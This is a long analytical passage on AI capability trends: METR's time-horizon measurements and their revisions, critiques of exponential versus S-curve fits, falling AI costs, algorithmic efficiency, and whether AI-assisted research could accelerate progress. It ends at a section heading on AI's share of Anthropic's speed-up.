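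The first major revision came in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows the effect on the doubling time.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
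| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend became steeper when METR revised its tasks, although the models were much the same. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. The trend for the whole period hardly changed, but METR had not retested the three oldest models, so both calculations used the same early data points.

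These differences in doubling time produce large differences in annual growth. A quantity that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, one that doubles every 131 days grows about 7-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

By then the tasks were becoming too easy. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then wrote harder tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported for METR that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

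### A rough check of the latest figure

An increase from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27) in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is longer than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

The two figures differ partly because METR fits a line through many models, whereas the rough check uses only two points, so an error in either point directly affects the result. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would grow 47-fold in 20 months, so they would have had to start at 34 minutes to reach 27 hours. That is possible, because 34 minutes is within the 95% confidence interval (32 to 106 minutes) of METR's revised 60-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025.

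The dates are also approximate. METR plots each horizon by the model's release date, while the check uses METR's publication dates. Moving either date by a month changes the result by about 0.2 months. The starting one-hour horizon was measured on the old tasks and the 27-hour horizon on new ones, so the two may not be on quite the same scale.

The 3.6-month doubling time is much shorter than the original seven months, but in January METR's revised figure for models from 2024 onwards was already shorter still, at 89 days, or 2.9 months. Horizons have clearly grown faster since 2024 than before it. It is uncertain whether they are growing faster now than a year ago.

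### Errors in the human times

To find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at METR's latest rate. METR's task set contained few very long tasks, and many of their human times were guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

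In January, Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her original forecast. That forecast may still have been too low, since a harder set of tasks could give the same model a shorter horizon. The two numbers would be easier to compare if METR had run the same models on both sets of tasks.

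METR's calculation also treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, removed that assumption and recalculated everything. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable:

- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.
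- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that affects every task equally does not change the doubling time. If all the human times were 2.3 times too short, the horizons of 1 and 27 hours would really be 2.3 and 62 hours, and the later one would still be 27 times the earlier one.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out of the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the 1-hour tasks, the 27 hours would correspond to 54, and the rough doubling time would fall from 4.2 months to 3.5. Even an error this large changes the doubling time only modestly, so the growth rate of horizons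 is more reliable than any single horizon.

### Equal multiples and unequal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, which can rise steeply in some places and gently in others:

log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

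Each AI has its own ability, α, and all the AIs share the same β and f. In a fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, which the model estimates from how the AIs performed on it.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for the AIs than a 3-minute one. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grow tenfold. At the original doubling time, METR's chart would show either increase as nearly two years of progress.

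To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted results on each group from the other four. Their models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AIs of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves were nearly the same, so the reanalysis gives little reason to change the recent figures.

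Future time-horizon estimates call for caution because nobody knows whether the relation between human time and difficulty stays straight beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the AI. If it steepens, they could stall while the AI continues to improve. METR's formula assumes a straight line, so it would not reveal either problem.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They point out that METR calculates an AI's horizon without using its release date, so the method doesn't force the points onto an exponential curve. But when they plotted each AI's ability α, suitably rescaled, it matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on its software tasks than of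 the length of the tasks AIs can do.

### Whether the exponential comes from people

That result fits the argument in Lewis's essay on scales, discussed in the previous section. He observes that the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with its raw score on METR's tasks, with about one doubling for every 6 percentage points. Going from a 1-hour horizon to an 8-hour one means solving about another 18% of the tasks. A chart of the raw scores would show two fairly straight lines, the second steeper than the first, and no explosive growth.

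Somebody still has to explain why equal gains in score correspond to equal multiples of human time. Lewis suggests that the reason lies in people. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them:

human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Under this formula, a task that is one unit more difficult takes 10 times as long, and a person with one more unit of ability does every task in a tenth of the time. If the maximum difficulty an AI can handle rises by 0.3 units every four months, its time horizon doubles every four months, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The horizon grows exponentially even though the difficulty limit rises linearly.

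Research on human testing gives the idea some support. Completion times tend to follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, and differences in ability multiply the time a task takes. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, METR's own staff were about 10 times as fast as the people it had hired to do the same tasks. The length of a task therefore depends on who does it, and METR would have measured longer or shorter horizons with different people.

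Lewis also thinks that treating horizons as proportional to capability leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so a minor update would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis admits that the error bars at that length are huge, but the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, where the measurements are better, also comes out larger than all the progress before it.

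METR has published an answer to part of this. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons, and similar trends at 80% reliability, so the growth is unlikely to be a quirk of one set of software tasks. These results are still consistent with Lewis's argument, because if the time humans need grows exponentially with difficulty in every field, horizons should grow exponentially in every field too.

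The better defence of the measure is that people sometimes care about time itself. A manager who wants to know how large a job she can give an AI without splitting it up needs the horizon in hours, and for her purposes the growth is exponential. Lewis grants that time might be the natural unit of capability, and that people's intuitions might compress it, as hearing compresses the intensity of sound.

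### The bend in 2024

Lewis suspects that the way METR assembled its tasks may explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. About a quarter of the tasks, including nearly all the shortest, come from a collection of single steps in software work. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of longer, multi-step tasks. Growth sped up at roughly the point where the best models could already complete the short tasks and were progressing to the longer ones.

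Long tasks probably separate models more sharply than short ones do. If an AI gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 10-step task 35% of the time. Raising the rate per step to 95% would raise its success on the whole task to 60%, but would add only 5 percentage points on a test of single steps. A steady gain in skill could therefore produce slow growth on short tasks and fast growth on long ones, and METR's single curve would bend where it passes from short to long tasks.

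Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks. When Lewis changed those failures to successes, the model's horizon became about 25% shorter, though a better record should make it longer. The failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. The shorter horizon supports this explanation, since it is what one would expect if the two collections need curves of different steepness.

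The January revision also shows that the choice of tasks can change the trend, because it shortened the doubling time for the period since 2024 by about a fifth. That change is much smaller than the gap between the long-run doubling time of 196 days and the later one of 89 days. But the revision added tasks only from HCAST, so it did not test the join Lewis has in mind.

Epoch AI explains the faster growth in its own measures by heavy training on checkable work, and the same explanation could also apply to METR's tasks. To separate this explanation from Lewis's, researchers could fit the trend on HCAST tasks alone, using models from well before and well after 2024. METR's original paper found a steeper trend on HCAST alone, which is consistent with Lewis's account, but the test would need more early models that could do at least some of the tasks.

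### What the tasks leave out

METR says that an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, or even a day's work for an experienced employee. But many people read METR's chart as a forecast about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that posts about the chart often imply or state that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

One reason is that most real work relies on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR's tasks come with everything a newcomer needs, and the people who did them were newcomers. If someone who knows the code works 10 times as fast as a newcomer, as METR's own staff did, a 2-hour task in METR's set would take that person 12 minutes.

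METR's tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. In its original study, AIs did worse on the messier tasks, and in later work their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. For example, code that passes its tests may still be badly documented or hard to maintain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports much shorter horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google, as discussed in a later section.

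Time horizons also differ between fields. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an AI with a horizon of a day in one field might have one of a few minutes in another. In some fields the measure hardly works, because the time a task takes humans poorly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this was true of understanding videos, and other researchers' finding that it was true of a wide range of office tasks.

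A 50% success rate is also a low standard. An assistant that fails half the time is useful only if somebody can easily spot the failures. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR has begun to test AI on work that a program can't score. One of the five tasks in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 is to rate the quality of conceptual arguments, and METR compares the AI's ratings with people's (METR, 2026). By contrast, another task is to speed up the training of a small language model, which METR scores by how long the training takes.

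Models have done far better on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on these tasks, mainly because of its result on the training contest and what Anthropic disclosed about it. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. On the coding and optimisation tasks in the November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

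In another judgment task in that update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of these designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR's rating of the models' test designs had improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

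These grades are ordinal, so they can't give a doubling time. Timing people wouldn't solve the problem either, because two researchers might each spend a week designing a test, and one might produce something excellent and the other something worthless. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

The split resembles the one in an earlier section between AI's proofs and its open-ended research. It also limits how far the 27-hour figure can support predictions about self-improving AI. Research needs long stretches of checkable engineering, where horizons are growing fast, but it also requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

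### How much novelty the tasks contain

METR's tasks are new to the AI in a weak sense. METR keeps some of them private and wrote the shortest ones itself, so a model should not be able to recite their answers. The long ones also contain surprises, such as a repair that exposes another fault. But software engineering is among the subjects most familiar to language models, and companies train their models heavily on similar exercises. In Chollet's terms, most of METR's tasks are probably known unknowns. Their instructions are accurate and, unlike in SAIL-ON, nothing changes partway through without warning.

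People and AIs also start the tasks with different knowledge. The people METR hired spent part of their recorded time getting used to an unfamiliar project, while a model may already know the programming library that a person has to look up. Some of a model's long horizon could therefore reflect wide knowledge rather than skill at handling the unfamiliar, but METR's figures don't show how much.

The terminal tasks by Singh and colleagues, covered in the first section, suggest how much hidden changes might matter. Average success there fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, which cuts the odds of success by a factor of 4.6. For the hypothetical AI at the start of this section, whose odds halve with each doubling in task length, the same cut would reduce the horizon from 4 hours to about 52 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, this is a setback of about eight months.

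The real effect could be smaller, because hidden changes slow people down too. If a person suddenly couldn't save new files to a folder, a 1-hour task might take 90 minutes, and METR would have to use the longer time in its formula. No one appears to have timed people on altered tasks. If METR added hidden changes to some of its tasks and timed both people and models on the altered versions, it could plot a second horizon for unfamiliar conditions. Comparing the two trends would show whether the ability to cope with novelty is growing as fast as the ability to do familiar work.

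## Exponential or S-shaped: fitted curves and the resources behind them

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but S-shaped curves also grow that way at first. To tell which kind of curve this is, researchers can study the shape of the results so far and ask whether the money, computing power and ideas behind them will run short.

### Why early data fit both curves

The logistic curve in the first section has a ceiling L, a pace k and an inflection point t₀. Long before t₀ it almost coincides with the exponential curve L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one formula by the other gives the gap between them:

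exponential / logistic = 1 + e^(k(t − t₀))

The time constant, 1/k, is the time the exponential takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72), which equals 1.44 doubling times. Three time constants before the inflection point, the exponential is only about 5% higher than the S-shaped curve (the ratio is 1 + e⁻³, or 1.05).

| Time constants from the inflection point | Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic, as a share of the ceiling | Exponential higher by |
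|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 5.0% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 2 before | 13.5% | 11.9% | 14% |
| 1 before | 36.8% | 26.9% | 37% |
| At the inflection point | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 after | 272% | 73% | 272% |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, their time constant is about 5 months. They could be 16 months from the inflection point of an S-curve and still lie within 5% of a perfect exponential. METR's measurements are much too rough to show a difference that small.

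Early data constrain the ceiling even less. They determine only the product L × e^(−kt₀), which stays the same if the ceiling doubles and the inflection point comes one doubling time later. Curves that level off at 100 hours and at 200 hours can therefore begin the same way.

Exponential and S-shaped curves become easier to tell apart near the inflection point, where an exponential fit starts to err consistently in one direction. A blog post from spring 2026, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, checks charts by the management professor Ethan Mollick for such errors. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, his exponential curve overestimated the scores of all eight of the latest models. On GDPval, a test of professional work, his curve was at 87% in early March and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% by late April.

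Both objections are correct. But the post also treats the charts as evidence that AI progress itself is slowing. They don't show this, because any percentage score has to level off. A fair test needs a measure without a maximum, such as the time horizon.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) ran that test in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* by fitting a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that an S-curve would put it far in the future.

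Their main evidence is that the logistic curve fits METR's measurements more closely than METR's exponential does. For each curve, they squared the difference between the curve and the measurement for each model, then averaged the squares. The average was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for the exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as METR usually gives them, these averages correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

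The comparison is less decisive than it looks because it favours the logistic curve in several ways. Ge and colleagues tested the curves on the same 15 models they had used to fit them. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic curve will always fit past data at least about as well as the best exponential. The logistic curve also has three adjustable numbers, one more than an exponential.

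METR had also fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves and scored both curves on the horizons. Using the horizons themselves gives the newest models nearly all the weight. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 had horizons of 5.4 and 138 minutes on METR's old tasks. If a curve is 20% too high for both, it misses GPT-4 by about 1 minute and GPT-5 by 28. After squaring, the error for GPT-5 counts about 650 times as much. The result therefore depends mostly on a handful of models from 2025, and only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point.

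Logarithms suit these data better because METR's errors are roughly proportional to its estimates. Its confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, runs from about half the estimate to nearly double. But on a logarithmic scale, a slowdown over a few months is hard to see against six years of growth. METR's line explains 98% of the variation in the logarithms, but even this close a fit doesn't rule out a recent slowdown.

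Ge and colleagues also tried a more flexible exponential model, which could have reproduced METR's curve almost exactly. It scored 2,875, more than eight times worse than METR's curve, because they fitted it to AI models' success rates on individual tasks instead. If the fitting method alone can make that much difference, a gap between 27 and 340 is weak evidence about the shape of progress.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They describe the comparison as unfair, consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are.

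### Base ability times reasoning

The paper also offers a reason to expect a plateau. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from model size, data and the early stages of training. Reasoning ability counts only for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and its successors. Each ability follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own in June 2026. In this model, reasoning models arrived just as the gains from larger models were running out, so the combined progress looked like one long exponential.

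A theorem in the paper describes the product of several logistic curves that are identical except for their evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the sum of the individual rates. Its growth then slows each time another curve levels off. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

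For example, three technologies that each double every year would together double every 4 months. If they levelled off one after another, the doubling time would rise to 6 months, then 12 months, and then growth would stop.

The growth rate of such a product can only fall, so the theorem alone can't explain why horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can explain this, because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and then raise the growth rate when it appears.

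Some evidence supports separating the two abilities. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss (error in predicting text). Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Training after pretraining had improved the models without a better base model.

But loss figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 for 13 of its models contradict the idea that progress on base models had stalled. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss on text from OpenAI's own codebase had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Loss is not the same as ability, and Radar Digital notes that progress on measures of capability did not speed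 up nearly as much.

### Horizons since the forecast

Ge and colleagues show the ceiling of their simple S-curve only in a chart, but it can be roughly estimated from the inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. That point lies between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour, and GPT-5, with a horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling should be between about 2 and 4.6 hours.

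METR's later measurements are well above that. Early in 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and by November the best public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks. The change of tasks can't account for the difference, because METR's January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, while the 27-hour figure is nearly six times the highest possible ceiling.

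The two-part model did better for a while, because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential before beginning to level off in July 2026. But at METR's original seven-month doubling time, horizons would have grown from 1 hour in March 2025 to only about 7 hours in November 2026. Both forecasts were too low, and the two-part model's, which predicted a plateau, was further off.

This disproves the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, but not S-curves in general. Horizons might still be following an S-curve with a much higher ceiling, since the early part of such a curve would look just like the record so far.

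### One S-curve after another

A plateau in one technology doesn't end exponential growth if another takes over. Ge and colleagues recognise this and read METR's forecast as assuming that new breakthroughs will keep coming. They point out that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but aren't guaranteed to continue.

For the exponential to continue, breakthroughs have to arrive at a steady pace, and each has to multiply horizons rather than add a fixed amount to them. Suppose each breakthrough multiplies horizons by 8 over two years and then levels off. That is three doublings in 24 months, so the long-run doubling time is 8 months. If the next breakthrough takes four years to deliver the same gain, the doubling time rises to 16 months. If each one adds 8 hours instead of multiplying by 8, growth becomes linear.

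A long record of breakthroughs is some reason to expect another, but it can't show when the next will arrive or how large it will be. Both depend partly on how much companies can spend on finding it.

### Exponential resources, linear progress

Many people who follow AI think that ability grows with the logarithm of the resources behind it. In symbols,

ability = a + b × log₁₀(resources)

Each tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount, b, to ability. If resources grow exponentially, their logarithm rises in a straight line, and so does ability.

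Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points to some index. If computing power quadruples each year, the index rises by 6 points a year. If growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, roughly a doubling every two years, the index still rises by 1.5 points a year. Progress would then be a quarter as fast, and anyone who expected an exponential might mistake it for a plateau.

This view is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons if, as Lewis suggested, the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty.

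Spending has grown exponentially. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Three more years of fourfold growth would take it to about $2.6 trillion a year. One company is unlikely to raise that much, so if ability rises with the logarithm of spending, progress will probably slow unless other inputs make up for it.

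Chollet makes a similar argument about science in the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*. The numbers of scientists and published papers have grown exponentially, but he regards these as measures of what science consumes. He judges its output using work by Michael Nielsen that rated the significance of discoveries over time. If output were growing exponentially, important discoveries should become more frequent each decade, and they don't appear to.

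He gives several reasons. The first people in a field make the easy discoveries, as the founder of information theory did. Those who come later have more to learn before they can contribute, need more expensive experiments, and spend more effort keeping up with one another's work. Science also improves its own tools, such as computers and the internet, but this has not made progress explode, because when one part of the system speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck.

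Chollet admits that this is not a proof. The evidence also has the measurement problem described earlier. People can say which of two discoveries mattered more, but "significance" has no units, so ratings can't establish that progress was linear. Some of these obstacles should also slow AI less than people, although expensive experiments would remain expensive. For example, a new copy of a model doesn't need years of study, because it starts with everything the original learned.

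### The falling cost of a given score

If AI becomes cheaper, a company can get more from the same money. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. They estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall for DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries.

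Their most striking example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, an o3 model could do it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The price fell about 80-fold per year, far faster than average, because prices drop fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available.

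| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| When a score is first reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |
| Average | 47% | 13-fold |

The cost of reaching a given score is therefore not falling strictly exponentially, because the time it takes to halve grows from about two months to more than five. The 13-fold figure is an average over scores of different ages. The rate also varies by subject, with costs falling 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Earlier estimates varied more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found costs fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found they fell 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

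One reader objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be funding part of the fall in prices. Subsidies can explain a single drop but not a long trend. A company that began selling at a tenth of its costs would cut prices tenfold once, which is less than one year's fall at the average rate.

Some of the gains at the frontier come from spending more on each task, so the cost of the best performance can rise. On a collection of logic puzzles discussed in *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, GPT-5.4 had the highest score and cost $8.08 per attempt, compared with $0.40 for the much weaker o3.

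### Better algorithms and training compute

Better methods also let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power, or compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a company also quadrupled its compute each year, the effect would be the same as increasing compute about 24-fold a year with unchanged methods.

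On the logarithmic view, with 10 points for each tenfold increase, that combination would add about 14 points a year, nearly 8 of them from efficiency. A company that could no longer afford more compute would lose less than half its rate of progress, provided its methods kept improving.

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that methods matter at least this much. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest models may still have used more,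 since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developing better methods takes many experiments.

Data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of publicly available training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on fairly easy questions. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

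If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is far below the sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han used only public methods and left out reinforcement learning, so they probably missed some of the progress inside companies. Their models were also very small, and some improvements help only large models.

### How feedback could speed up growth

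AI now does part of the research that produces better methods. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this to speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If better AI speeds up research, and that research in turn improves AI, growth could become faster than exponential.

Feedback alone is not enough for this, because research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of the process turn on a single number:

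r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling its efficiency doubles the research it can do in a given time. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but the AI also works twice as fast, so the doubling time stays constant. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research as the last, so the doubling time gets shorter. If r is 0.5, each takes four times as much, so the doubling time gets longer.

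| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

If r were 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so growth would have to hit some limit before then. If r were below 1, AI would keep improving itself, but more and more slowly. Growth would be exponential only if r were exactly 1.

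The figures in this section don't settle which side of the line AI is on, because they disagree about efficiency by enough to reverse the answer. Here r is the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly rise in spending on compute. With a sixfold gain and a fourfold rise, r = log 6 / log 4, or about 1.3, which points to an explosion. With the 1.9-fold gain implied by Patel and Han's results, r is below 0.5. Both estimates are crude, because companies spend much of that money on serving customers, compute is only one input to research, and the figures cover different years.

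### What could prevent an explosion

Davidson examines one reason estimates of r may be too high. Some new methods help little at small scale but a lot at large scale. In the past, companies applied such methods to ever larger training runs, which made the methods look better. With a fixed stock of chips, that extra gain would disappear.

In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. At the old scale, however, the new methods might improve efficiency only 2.5-fold. Davidson considers this kind of correction small, but it would lower the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, enough to reduce an r of 1.3 to just under 1.

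Chips could limit research more directly, because experiments need them too. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips could run only a thousandth as many experiments per researcher. The extra researchers would help only by choosing better experiments or learning more from each one.

Any step that AI can't speed up also limits the speed of the whole process, as Chollet argues about science. Suppose writing code takes 60% of the time in a research project, and choosing and running experiments takes the other 40%. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 46% as long as before, so research is about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents handled the engineering well but chose poor research directions, which suggests that this kind of bottleneck was real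 in 2026.

An older essay, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, also cites data shortages and slow physical experiments. It argues that AI can practise in simulation only where people already know the rules, as in chess or Go, and so can't produce much new knowledge that way. This was too pessimistic about mathematics and programming, where proof checkers and automatic tests let models practise with little human help. It is still a good point about medicine, where people have to run clinical trials.

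The essay also compares AI methods with sorting algorithms, which improved most in their first few years and only slightly since. Readers replied that much better methods must be possible, because people learn from far less data than language models do. One agreed that growth would eventually level off, but expected it to do so far above human ability. The two sides thus agreed on the S-shape but disagreed about its ceiling, which can't be determined from early data.

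Recent accelerations may not come from feedback. Progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025, and some people credit AI coding agents (the next section covers the company's internal records). A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread, notes that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend had also roughly doubled, but in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's trend did not change then. Each company had one speed-up of about the same size, which could mean that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

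Feedback should keep shortening doubling times, whereas a new technique spreading between companies should raise each company's growth rate once. Telling the two apart will take more than a year of data after the latest change. Companies could help sooner by publishing the comparison Davidson asks for, of models trained with each year's methods on the same amount of compute.

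## Records of AI at work inside the companies that build it

The companies that build AI also use it for their own research, and in 2026 some began to publish records of how well it performs. This work is messier than a test because instructions may be incomplete, the code is private, and nobody has checked beforehand that a task is possible. The records are also relevant to the feedback described in the previous section, because the work is making better AI.

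### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

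METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

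The result depends partly on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as a steady trend with one jump at Claude Mythos. Recent internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic has probably sped up by less than 1.9 times.

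### How much of the speed-up came from AI

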